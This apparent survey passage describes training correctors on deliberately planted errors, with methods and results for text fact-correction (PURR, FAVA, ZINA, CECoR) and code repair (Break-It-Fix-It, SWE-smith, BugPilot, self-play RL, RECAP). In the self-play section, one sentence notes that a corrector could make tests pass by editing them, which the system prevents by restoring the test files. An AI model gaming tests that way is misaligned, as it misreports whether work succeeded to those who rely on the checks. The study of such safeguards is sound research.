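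DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, instead adds errors to the reference labels. For each sentence, it writes five wrong versions of the labels, each with one element changed, such as "food general" in place of "food quality". The set also includes one identity pair per sentence, in which the draft and the correction are the same. With the default equal weights, identity pairs make up about a sixth of the training signal before filtering.

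The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of reference labels that the model finds.

| System | Rest15 | Rest16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter alone | 49.75 | 61.33 |
| With corrector, no identity pairs | 50.15 | 61.83 |
| With corrector and identity pairs | 52.40 | 62.80 |

The corrector gained only 0.4 and 0.5 points without identity pairs, compared with 2.65 and 1.47 with them, so most of the improvement depended on these pairs. Chen and colleagues didn't need them because they gave their correctors only wrong queries, whereas LM-Corrector reads every draft, including correct ones.

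The planted errors were meant to resemble the drafter's near misses, and 60% of the drafter's errors on Rest15 did involve a single wrong element. Correction reduced the number of these single-element errors only from 260 to 240. Wrong opinion words, for example, fell from 150 to 138, while wrong categories rose from 42 to 44, partly because the corrector had fixed the other wrong elements in some labels that began with more than one.

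## Correct passages with errors added by a language model

Developers can add errors to ordinary prose, much as *Generate Then Correct* adds them to labels. They prompt a language model to introduce mistakes into a passage they know is correct, then train the corrector to restore the original.

The corrections are as good as the original passages, and adding errors to a text takes much less skill than correcting them, so even a model that corrects poorly can supply good pairs. The method's weakness is its limited error coverage, because the drafts contain only the kinds of errors that the prompt calls for and the model tends to generate.

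PURR and FAVA use such pairs to train correctors that check a draft against retrieved documents. For a damaged draft y, its original y′ and the retrieved documents E, the loss is −log p(y′ | y, E).

### PURR: damaged summaries of web pages

In *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) made about 6,000 pairs, each starting from a question. A search engine found web pages, and a small relevance model selected up to four relevant passages. GPT-3.5 then summarised these passages, and the summary became the correction. For a question about who will be the new coach of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, the summary describes Dan Campbell as the new head coach, with "23 years of NFL experience, 12 as a coach and 11 as a player".

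A second prompt has GPT-3.5 make a given number of false but believable changes. The model first lists the changes and then makes them. In the draft, Campbell is an assistant coach with "19 years of NFL experience, 12 as a coach and 7 as a player". The false numbers still add up, so the corrector cannot find the error by arithmetic and has to check the evidence. The corrector reads four passages with each draft. If the search found fewer than four relevant passages, irrelevant ones fill the remaining places, which teaches the corrector to ignore irrelevant text.

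The whole set cost about $250. The corrector is T5-large, with about 770 million parameters. In use, another T5 model generates search questions about the draft, and the corrector takes the search results as input.

Chen and colleagues tested PURR on real model output, using three sets of 150 drafts. In two sets, Google's PaLM answered factual questions (Natural Questions) and questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). In the third, Google's LaMDA wrote replies in conversations (QReCC). The baselines were EFEC and RARR. EFEC is also a T5 corrector, trained on Wikipedia claims. RARR prompts the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to compare the draft with each piece of evidence in turn. In each cell of the table, the numbers on either side of the arrow show how far the evidence supports the text before and after correction, as judged by a separate model. The last number is the share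 of the draft's text that the corrector kept. All figures are percentages.

| Corrector | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 44.7 → 63.9, kept 39.6 | 37.2 → 58.2, kept 31.0 | 18.4 → 47.2, kept 39.0 |
| RARR | 44.7 → 53.8, kept 89.6 | 37.2 → 44.6, kept 89.9 | 18.4 → 28.7, kept 80.1 |
| PURR | 44.8 → 59.8, kept 91.0 | 36.9 → 47.1, kept 92.0 | 16.8 → 33.0, kept 85.8 |

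PURR raised support more than RARR did on all three sets while changing less of the text. It also took about 2 seconds per draft on one ordinary GPU, while RARR took 40 seconds on dozens of Google's specialised chips. EFEC achieved the highest support, but only by rewriting most of each draft.

Much of the text remained unsupported after correction, mostly because the search hadn't found the necessary evidence. Chen and colleagues examined 20 corrected answers with very low support and traced the problem to the search questions or the search itself in 16 of them, and to the corrector in only one.

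On Natural Questions, PURR also never noticeably lowered the support of an answer whose support started above 90%, even though every training draft contained planted errors. It may have learned to change text only where it conflicts with the evidence, which would protect correct answers whenever the search finds the right pages.

### FAVA: six types of error, inserted in turn

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, planted a wider range of errors. They sorted the factual errors in model-written text into six types:

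- Entity: a wrong name, date or similar detail.
- Relation: a wrong verb, preposition or adjective.
- Contradictory sentence: a whole sentence that the evidence contradicts.
- Invented: a statement about something that does not exist.
- Subjective: an opinion that has no place in a factual answer.
- Unverifiable: a claim that web searches neither confirm nor refute.

Mistakes in arithmetic and logic are outside this scheme.

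The training set has 35,074 examples, about 30,000 from Wikipedia articles and 5,000 from question–answer pairs. ChatGPT rewrote each Wikipedia passage in a random style, such as a blog post, a speech or a text message. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time, keeping the earlier ones. ChatGPT mixed up the error types when prompted to insert several at once. The finished Wikipedia passages contained 3.1 errors on average.

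In one original sentence, the knapsack problem belongs to "combinatorial optimization" and the goal is to maximise the total value of some items within a weight limit. The inserting model changes "combinatorial optimization" to "sequential search" and "value" to "weight", and puts tags around the old and new words. A program then removes the tags and the old words to make the draft. For the target, it reverses the tags, so the corrector learns to mark "sequential search" for deletion, label it as an entity error, and insert "combinatorial optimization".

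Because the target contains the whole draft with the edits marked in it, the loss registers deletions as well as replacements.

The corrector is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Its input is the draft together with the original Wikipedia passage and four related paragraphs in random order. Generating the data cost about $3,000.

Some of the planted errors are unrealistic. In one example, the 3DO Interactive Multiplayer, a games console, becomes the "3DO Interactive Singleplayer", which a real model is unlikely to write. Reviewers rated 50 examples for realism from 0 to 2, where 1 means at least half the errors in a passage were plausible. The average was 1.36, compared with 0.9 when a model inserted all the errors at once. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) extends FAVA's approach to 30 languages and reports that people found just over half of GPT-4's planted errors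 convincing.

Mishra and colleagues tested FAVA on biographies written by three models. They scored each biography by the estimated percentage of its claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Corrector | ChatGPT drafts | Alpaca 13B drafts | Alpaca 7B drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved documents | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 13B with retrieved documents | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
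| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

FAVA was the only corrector that improved all three sets. Its gain on Alpaca 13B's drafts ranged from 1.7 points with one retrieved document as evidence to 9.3 with five well-chosen and well-ordered ones.

A corrector can raise this score by deleting doubtful claims. FAVA replaces wrong entities and relations but deletes the other four types of error, so the gains do not show that the biographies contained more true facts after editing. In a separate check of 50 outputs, annotators accepted 63.5% of FAVA's edits, compared with 17.2% for ChatGPT with retrieval.

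### Errors the prompts leave out

PURR's prompt instructs the corrupting model not to remove any information, although one of its examples drops the Joad family from a description of *The Grapes of Wrath*. FAVA's scheme has no category for missing facts. A corrector trained on either set therefore has few examples to learn from in which the correction adds something the draft should have mentioned. The tests do not expose this weakness because they score only the claims that are present.

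A different prompt can introduce omissions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes "crucial omission" among its four kinds of planted error. When Gemini 3 Flash tried to improve the damaged answers without feedback, it addressed 84.0% of the omissions and 75.0% of the swapped entities. A strong model can evidently address most planted omissions, though real ones may be harder to notice.

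A draft can also mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, a model asked how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth might accurately describe the Moon's phases instead. PURR and FAVA train their correctors on the draft and the evidence without the user's question, so the correctors cannot learn to detect when a draft answers the wrong question.

Falsehoods that the corrupting model treats as true are even harder to add. Suppose that both this model and the drafter treat 27.3 days as the period of the Moon's phases, when the correct figure is 29.5. The drafter will make this mistake often. The corrupting model, when asked to make a correct passage false, will choose a figure that it treats as false, such as 35. It might choose 27.3 because that figure contradicts the passage, but nothing in the prompt favors that choice. The same error can even get into the correction, since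 a language model also wrote PURR's summaries and reworded FAVA's articles.

*FRED* (2025), which applies FAVA's approach to finance, uses three models to insert errors. This makes the drafts less dependent on one model's tendencies, but it does not help when all three have learned the same false information.

These gaps matter less when the corrector has evidence to check the draft against. A corrector that has learned to replace whatever conflicts with a document can fix "27.3 days" without having seen that mistake in training, which is probably why PURR and FAVA improved real drafts. Correctors without evidence have a harder task. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) that planted errors in reasoning did little to teach models to correct their own mistakes.

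A model that catches every real error may also flag many correct passages. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors planted in scientific peer reviews and tested it on 1,161 real reviews with 20 genuine errors. The detector found all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and a corrector that acted on each one could do more harm than good.

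### How far planted errors differ from real ones

FAVA's six error types occur in roughly equal numbers in the training data, but not in real answers. Entity errors made up 21.2% of the planted errors but 55.7% of the errors by Llama 2 70B, while relation errors made up 19.9% of the planted errors and 2.8% of Llama's. About 39% of the planted errors would have to change type for the two distributions to match. The paper's appendix gives quite different figures for real errors, with unverifiable claims at 40.3% instead of 6.3%, but they happen to imply the same 39%.

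*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) compared planted and real errors in image descriptions more closely. 211 annotators marked the errors in 6,854 descriptions written by 12 models. OpenAI's o3-mini planted errors in model-written descriptions in which annotators had found none, so the drafts have the style of real model output. This produced 20,000 training examples.

| Type of error | Words per error, real | Words per error, planted | Share, real | Share, planted |
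|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.47 | 1.15 | 41.6% | 37.4% |
| Attribute, such as colour | 1.32 | 1.01 | 31.1% | 15.8% |
| Number | 1.18 | 1.07 | 10.5% | 15.4% |
| Relation | 1.78 | 1.25 | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Named person or place | 2.99 | 1.77 | 4.6% | 10.4% |
| Text visible in the image | 1.79 | 1.50 | 3.2% | 7.8% |

Wada and colleagues describe the planted and real errors as generally similar. The shares of each error type match more closely than in FAVA, since only about 19% of the planted errors would have to change type to make the shares equal. But planted errors are shorter than real ones in all six categories, and those about named people and places are 41% shorter. This is probably partly because the prompt lets o3-mini replace words but not add any, whereas a model describing a picture can add a whole sentence about a dog that isn't there. Attribute errors are only half as common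 as in real descriptions because the researchers deliberately favoured rarer types.

Real errors also lead to one another. A model that mentions a non-existent apple may go on to describe its colour and position. ZINA's pipeline therefore records which planted errors depend on which. It then makes varied drafts by removing some errors at random, along with any errors that depend on them. The system's overall score for finding and fixing real errors fell from 44.0 to 37.6 when Wada and colleagues halved the chance of removal, and to 34.5 when they used a removal rule that left mostly unconnected errors. The choice of planted errors seems to matter a good deal, though each result comes from a single training run.

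Even when lengths and frequencies are similar, planted errors can differ in kind from a model's real ones. For example, a planted error may turn a red bicycle blue, while a real model may tend to get colours wrong only in shadow. The right errors to plant also depend on who writes the drafts. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In 23, the writer had typed the wrong character for a word with the right sound, a mistake that hardly ever appears in collections of model errors. Another 30 errors involved more than replacing a word, so a program that only swaps words would never produce them.

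### Sampling errors from measured rates

Where errors are small and local, a developer can measure how often each kind occurs and add errors to correct text at the same rates. Bourne (2024), in *Scrambled text*, did this for software that reads scanned nineteenth-century newspapers. He aligned the software's output with accurate transcriptions from three collections. For every character, he counted how often the software read it correctly, deleted it, replaced it or added another character after it.

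A program can add errors to a text by sampling from these rates, and it can rescale the rates to add more or fewer errors. Suppose the software reads "e" correctly 90% of the time, turns it into "c" 6% of the time and deletes it 4% of the time. To double the number of errors while keeping the same ratio between the two types, the program raises the error rates to 12% and 8% and lowers the correct rate to 80%.

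GPT-4o wrote 11,000 articles in nineteenth-century styles, and Bourne trained Llama 3.1 8B to restore damaged excerpts from 10,000 of them. On one newspaper collection, the corrector lowered the median character error rate from 17% to 12%. Claude Opus, a far larger model, reached 7% without this training.

Correctors trained on real pairs from the three collections did worse overall, but they had less training data, and one collection consisted of very short extracts. On the more heavily damaged half of the test articles, a corrector trained on real pairs ranked first and the one trained on planted errors ranked third. Bourne suggests that his sampling method is too simple for such text because it treats each character independently, while a stain or fold damages many neighbouring characters at once.

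Training texts with 5% to 20% of characters wrong generally worked best, and too little damage was better than too much. A corrector trained only on badly damaged text may learn to change words that are correct. Surprisingly, mixing several levels of damage did not help.

Adding errors from a table of error rates works only when the list of possible errors is short, like the list of characters a scanner can confuse with "e". A language model can get a date, a motive or a whole argument wrong, and no table could cover all of these errors. A developer could instead train the model that adds errors on real mistakes, as some have done with computer code.

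### Adding reinforcement learning

*CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses planted errors only as a first stage. Its system, CECoR, corrects claims that combine several facts. GPT-4o mini splits a true claim into reasoning steps, changes one step and writes the result as a new sentence. For example, it changes "wider" to "narrower" in the true claim that José Echegaray had a wider range of professions than the novelist Graham Swift.

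Some changes don't make a claim false. When Iwamoto and colleagues added errors to newspaper text, they discarded about 20% of certain replacements because the new word meant the same as the old one. CECoR therefore keeps a damaged claim only if it contradicts the evidence, reads fluently, still requires at least two reasoning steps, has a reasonable length and differs from the original.

After supervised fine-tuning on these pairs, the corrector is trained by reinforcement learning on false claims from fact-checking datasets, which come without corrections. GPT-4o mini scores each attempted correction for agreement with the evidence, similarity to the draft and fluency, and the corrector is rewarded for high scores. A correction can therefore be rewarded even if it differs from the original text. In the Echegaray example, a corrector with only supervised training left the false claim unchanged,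 while one with reinforcement learning kept "narrower" and changed the name to Graham Swift, which also makes the claim true.

The table shows scores from three language model judges on claims from HOVER, a dataset of multi-step claims. The correctors are Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Corrector | GPT-4o mini as judge | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
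| Draft left unchanged | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 1B, supervised only | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1B, with reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 3B, supervised only | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 3B, with reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Reinforcement learning raised the 1B corrector's score by 0.28 with GPT-4o mini as judge and by 0.07 with DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it by 0.02 with Gemini. The 3B corrector's score rose with all three judges, by 0.38, 0.21 and 0.12 respectively. GPT-4o mini's scores probably exaggerate the benefit, because it also supplied the training reward. The two independent judges scored the 3B corrector equal to or slightly below a prompted GPT-4o mini, the model that added the errors.

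Filtering the planted pairs also matters. Without the filter, the 1B corrector's score fell from 0.34 to 0.25 after supervised training and from 0.62 to 0.48 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not use the planted pairs, so a poor start apparently limits what it can achieve. A T5 corrector trained only on the pairs lost just 0.02 without the filter. GPT-4o mini gave all of these scores.

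HOVER has no corrections of its own, so Zhu and colleagues made its test drafts with the same method they used for training. The supervised correctors were therefore tested on the kind of error they were trained on. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that an error detector's score reflects both the detector and its benchmark, and the same caution applies to the correctors' scores on HOVER.

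FECDATA, a set of single-fact claims with human-written corrections, avoids this problem. Reinforcement learning raised the 3B corrector's score on it from 0.49 to 0.94, although GPT-4o mini was the only judge. Zhu and colleagues call the false claims in their second stage naturally occurring, but FECDATA comes from FEVER, whose makers had people alter Wikipedia sentences on purpose. At least in that dataset, the errors came from people rather than a language model, and none was made by a drafter trying to answer a question.

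## Code broken by a trained model and checked by a parser

Code is useful for making training pairs because public code contains many real errors and a program can check repairs automatically. *Break-It-Fix-It* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2021) uses both advantages to train a breaker, a model that turns correct code into broken code. The paper checks Python code with a parser, which works out the code's structure and reports an error if it cannot. For C, it uses a compiler, which also catches mistakes such as undeclared variables.

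### One round, step by step

The method needs no human corrections, only a large collection of code that the parser sorts into good and broken. To get started, a simple rule drops, inserts or replaces one to three tokens in good code, and a first corrector learns to undo the damage. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run the corrector on real broken code, and keep a repair only if the parser accepts it.
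2. Train the breaker on these pairs in reverse, so that it reads the repaired code and writes the broken original.
3. Run the breaker on good code, and keep its output only if the parser rejects it.
4. Train the corrector on the pairs from steps 1 and 3, and start again.

Let c be 1 for code that parses and 0 for code that does not, f the corrector and b the breaker. The two sets of pairs, each written as (draft, correction), are

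real drafts: (y, f(y)) where c(y) = 0 and c(f(y)) = 1

planted errors: (b(g), g) where c(g) = 1 and c(b(g)) = 0

The line `raise OSError, "msg"` was valid in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3. In step 1, the corrector replaces the comma with parentheses around the message, giving `raise OSError("msg")`. The parser accepts this, so the pair is kept. In step 2, the breaker learns to turn the new form into the old one. In step 3, it is given a correct function that deletes a database record, and it changes `raise ValueError("duplicate …")` to `raise ValueError, "duplicate …"`. The parser rejects the result, so it can be used as a draft. In step 4, the corrector trains on both pairs. It repaired 61.3% of errors of this kind at first and 98.7% after one round.

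The two sets have opposite strengths. The first pairs a person's error with a model's correction, and the second pairs a model's error with the code a programmer originally wrote.

### Real errors and the breaker's errors

Yasunaga and Liang collected 3 million short Python snippets from GitHub, of which about 38,000 did not parse. They held out 15,000 of these for testing. A corrector trained on random errors, the earlier method, repaired 62.0% of the test snippets, and two rounds raised this to 90.5%. The second dataset, DeepFix, contains C programs by students in an introductory course, about 7,000 of which do not compile. The first corrector for this dataset was DrRepair, the best earlier system, which had been trained on hand-designed imitations of common mistakes. Its accuracy rose from 66.1% to 71.7%.

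The table separates the sources of the gain on the Python data.

| Further training after the first corrector | Repaired |
|---|---|
| More random errors | about 63% |
| Real broken code only | 88.6% |
| The breaker's errors only | 84.6% |
| Both | 90.5% |
| Both, without the parser's check | 84.0% |
| The breaker's errors only, without the check | 80.1% |

Real broken code alone accounts for 26.6 of the 28.5 points, and the breaker adds only 1.9. The breaker helps more when real errors are scarce. With a tenth of the broken code, about 2,300 snippets, accuracy was 78.5% without the breaker and 86.7% with it. The third row shows that planted errors can produce most of the gain if the model that plants them has learned from real ones. On DeepFix, the breaker added 1.2 points, or about 17 programs in the test set.

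Accuracy by type of error shows what random damage had failed to teach:

| Type of error | Test snippets | First corrector | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced parentheses | 3,999 | 87.7% | 94.2% |
| Indentation | 6,307 | 39.4% | 85.9% |
| Other invalid syntax | 4,749 | 70.5% | 93.5% |
| – missing colon | 663 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| – redundant pair of parentheses | 698 | 13.8% | 89.4% |

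Dropping a token at random often removes a colon, so the first corrector's training data contained many missing colons. It contained very few redundant pairs of parentheses, because random damage creates them only by inserting two matching tokens in the right places. Indentation errors often need paired changes too. In one example, the first corrector indented a line correctly but left the next line too far to the right. Indentation alone accounts for about 19.5 points of the overall gain.

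### Code that parses but does the wrong thing

A parser checks only the code's syntax. Suppose a snippet contains `price * (quantity + extra`. Adding a closing parenthesis after either `quantity` or `extra` makes it valid, but the two versions calculate different amounts. A corrector could also make the snippet parse by deleting the whole line.

Yasunaga and Liang limit such damage by accepting a repair only if it is fewer than five token edits away from the draft. They acknowledge that the limit is a substitute for checking that the meaning is preserved, which is hard to automate. The limit rules out rewriting a function, but both repairs in the example need only one new token, so both pass. The 90.5% is therefore the share of snippets that parse after a small change, and the share restored to what the programmer meant may be lower. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) applies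 a stricter test to Break-It-Fix-It and other tools, checking whether they recover the fixes that people made to 20,000 Python errors from Stack Overflow.

A wrong repair that parses goes directly into the corrector's training data. It also trains the breaker, but does less harm there because the breaker learns from it only how to damage code, and the corrections for that damaged code are still the programmers' original code.

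The corrector needs no identity pairs, because it receives only code that the parser has rejected.

### Bugs that break a test

Tests check more than a parser does, because they run the code and compare its behaviour with what the programmer expected. A developer can plant a bug that tests can detect by changing working code and keeping the change if a test that used to pass now fails.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) planted about 50,000 bugs this way in 128 Python projects, at a total cost of $1,360. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried to repair the bugs, and a smaller model was trained on full records of Claude's successful attempts rather than on the original code. The buggy code is the draft, the stronger model's repair is the correction, and tests filter both.

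The researchers compared four ways of making bugs. For each, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of successful repairs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| How the bugs were made | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| A model adds a bug on request | 5.7% (±1.5) |
| Rules change the code | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 8.8% (±1.7) |
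| A model undoes a real change | 9.2% (±1.7) |

The last three are too close to rank, but asking a model for a bug was clearly a poor method. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompted models often plant very simple bugs, and that GPT-4 sometimes labelled them with comments such as "Here is the bug". More than half of the broken Python programs in one earlier benchmark did not parse.

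They therefore trained a breaker on 10,310 pairs of rejected and accepted answers to programming problems, with both answers in each pair written by the same person. When they trained models to write out the whole broken program, the models often returned the original program unchanged, much like HelpSteer3's corrector. Training the breaker to write only the changed lines, with some context, worked better. They sampled ten versions of each of 3,438 programs and removed duplicates, large rewrites, programs that did not parse and programs that still passed every test. This left 12,629 bugs, or 37% of the samples, which they published as a benchmark.

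Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, trained breakers on 13,407 real bug fixes in reverse. One version writes the damaged code directly, and the other describes the bug in words for another model to implement. Three software engineers compared the planted bugs with real ones and judged which were more likely to occur in practice. They chose the planted bug in 55.9% of cases for the first version and 61.2% for the second, which suggests that the planted bugs look plausible.

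One coding model solved 91.8% of the real issues but only 48.5% and 33.2% of the two sets of planted ones. Models may have seen some of the real issues in training, which would exaggerate the difference in difficulty. The study did not train a repair model on the planted bugs, so it cannot show whether they are more useful for training.

### Deliberate and accidental bugs

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared planted bugs with accidental ones. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 either to introduce a subtle bug or to add a new feature without breaking the existing program. If the new feature broke a test, they kept the result as an accidental bug.

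The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 successful repairs of other bugs, then trained it on about 1,200 more from one of four sources. The last column shows results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the extra bugs | Files changed per bug | Claude's repair rate | Issues solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra bugs | – | – | 49.9% |
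| Planted on request | 1.3 | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | 65.9% | 50.5% |
| Human changes undone | 2.6 | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| Accidents while adding a feature | 4.2 | 41.4% | 51.9% |

Training on accidental bugs worked best and training on deliberate ones gave no benefit, but the difference was about ten issues out of 500. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

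Sonwane and colleagues attribute the advantage of accidental bugs to their realism. Accidental bugs match real ones better in type, while deliberate ones mostly involve stored state and shared data, which the prompt had suggested. But deliberate bugs are much closer in size to the test issues, which involve 1.2 files on average. Accidental bugs change about ten times as much text as deliberate ones and are harder to repair, so difficulty may explain the advantage as well as realism does.

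Language models can also produce realistic bugs. *SWE-Synth* (2025) had language models rewrite parts of programs and kept the faulty versions. A model trained on these bugs solved 15.33% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 13% for one trained on manually collected bugs, a difference of seven issues.

### Training the breaker and corrector together

Break-It-Fix-It alternates between two models. Newer systems often train one model in both roles with reinforcement learning, so that the bugs change as the corrector improves. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, reward the breaker according to s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

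reward = 1 − 1.8s, for 0 < s < 1

The model that writes the bugs receives a reward of 0.55 for a bug that one in four repair attempts fixes, −0.8 for a bug that all or none of the attempts fix, and −1 for an invalid bug. The corrector is rewarded only if every test passes. It could make them pass by editing them, so the system restores the original test files before checking the repair.

This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 issues. It also beat reinforcement learning that used issues and tests prepared by people. The elaborate reward was hardly better than rewarding any valid bug, but the breaker's instructions mattered. A plain request for bugs led to trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Instructions to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing these with instructions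 to undo past changes worked best. The system also reuses failed repairs as new drafts, which adds some of the corrector's own mistakes to its training.

Checking bugs with tests does not keep them realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model as both breaker and corrector on short Python tasks. The model kept getting better at repairing its own bugs, but its repairs of bugs from people and other models improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. The researchers then mixed 900 reference bugs into the corrector's training and gave the breaker a bonus for writing similar ones.

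The table gives the share of bugs repaired on 127 tasks, with four broken solutions per task. Annotators planted the bugs in the first column by making one to four small edits to a correct solution. The bugs in the last two columns are mistakes that models made when trying to solve the tasks.

| Reference bugs | Planted by people | Model's mistakes, edited by people | Qwen 7B's mistakes | gpt-oss-20b's mistakes |
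|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| From people only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| From models only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| From all four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Training with the full set of reference bugs and the bonus raised the average from 29.1% to 36.1%. Mixing in the bugs without the bonus gave 29.5%, and the bonus alone gave 30.9%, so the two worked much better together. Even the best system repaired planted bugs about three times as often as models' natural mistakes on the same tasks. A planted bug leaves most of a correct solution in place, while a model that misunderstood the task may have written the wrong program throughout.

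Bugs can also be too hard to learn from. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each of 63 planted bugs four times. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and succeeded on 3. Their form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the others at the same bug, so the model learned nothing from these 50 bugs (79.4%).

A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. Liang and colleagues train the student on such repairs when the stronger model succeeds in at least two of four attempts. They then return to reinforcement learning on bugs that the student now sometimes repairs. The student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for training without the stronger model. The stronger model scored 38.5%.

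### A corrector for finished patches

A patch is a set of changes meant to fix a bug, and coding models often write patches that are far longer than necessary. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, trained a 27-billion-parameter corrector, RECAP, to shorten them. Its 5,540 training examples come from three sources:

- In 1,227 examples, the draft and the correction are two working solutions to the same programming problem, and the correction keeps more of the original code.
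- In 533, the draft is a real change that mixes a bug fix with other work, and the correction is the fix alone.
- The other 3,780 use developers' own concise patches as corrections. For most of the drafts, GPT-5.2 either padded the developer's patch with needless code or wrote ten long patches from scratch, of which the researchers kept the longest.

The third group includes 328 identity pairs and 822 examples for preference training. Each preference example pairs the developer's patch, which is the preferred one, with a longer patch sampled from the partly trained corrector.

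RECAP then rewrote patches from four coding systems on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the results when it rewrote every patch with no test afterwards. The rates and break-even points are calculated from the paper's counts, which omit a few issues for three of the systems.

| Coding system | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Break rate | Fix rate | Right at first | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
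| Agentless | 27 | 31 | 11% | 13% | 51% | 55% |
| SWE-agent | 19 | 43 | 6% | 26% | 67% | 82% |
| Moatless | 28 | 24 | 8% | 17% | 71% | 68% |
| OpenHands | 19 | 23 | 5% | 17% | 72% | 76% |

In total, RECAP broke 93 of 1,300 correct patches and repaired 121 wrong ones. The average patch shrank from more than three times the size of the developers' patches to about the same size. For Moatless, the share of correct patches was already above the break-even point, so correction lowered the number of correct patches.

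Keeping a rewrite only if it passes the tests reduced broken patches to zero and raised the totals by 23 to 42. But the same tests decide the benchmark score, so this filter could not lower it. In ordinary use, a developer has only the project's existing tests, which may miss the bug or accept a wrong repair.

Supervised fine-tuning alone made RECAP worse than the untrained model, with an average of 276 issues solved compared with 293. Preference training raised the average to 332. Luo and colleagues say preference training taught the corrector not to cut too much, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the training data, because the rejected patches were chosen for being too long.

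## Planted errors compared with a model's own errors

The corrector that Choi and colleagues trained repaired planted bugs about three times as often as models' natural mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that such a gap remains even when planted errors look like real ones, which suggests that differences in appearance alone don't explain it.

Wu and colleagues took their idea from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because its training data never showed how to get back to the centre. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues hoped that planting mistakes in worked solutions would similarly teach language models to recover.

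### Planting errors in worked solutions

The experiment used three small open models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion each. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, the researchers trained one version of each model only on correct step-by-step solutions, and another on data in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors at random steps.

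A solution to 1234 × 5678 multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and then adds up the results. With a planted error, the first addition looks like this:

1. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252.
2. Ah! I made a mistake.
3. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252.

The solution then continues from the right number. Each planted error creates a draft–correction pair inside a longer text, with the wrong step as the draft and the original step as the correction. The loss covers the second and third lines but not the first, so the model reads the error without learning to write it.

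To make the errors realistic, the researchers studied the mistakes of two trained models and wrote six rules for planting similar ones. Half of the errors in addition steps involve a carry, as in the example. The others change one or two digits or add a small random number. In Sudoku, the correct solutions fill a cell only when a single digit is possible there. Half the planted errors are invalid moves, such as repeating a digit in a row, and half fill a cell while more than one digit is still possible there. The researchers also asked language models to plant errors, but the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one.

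To test a model, the researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as corrected if the step after that was right. Some of the errors were planted. The others were real errors made by a version of the model trained only on correct solutions, not by the tested model itself.

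### High coverage, poor transfer

The researchers measured error coverage on multiplication. For each model, they collected 100 solutions with a real error, went back to the point just before it, and used the planting program to generate 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. They counted the real error as covered if any of these versions matched it exactly. Coverage was 95% for Qwen, 99% for Gemma and 96% for Llama.

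This test is generous, because even an error that the program plants once in 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of counting as covered. But in 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's, the program produced the model's exact error more than 15% of the time.

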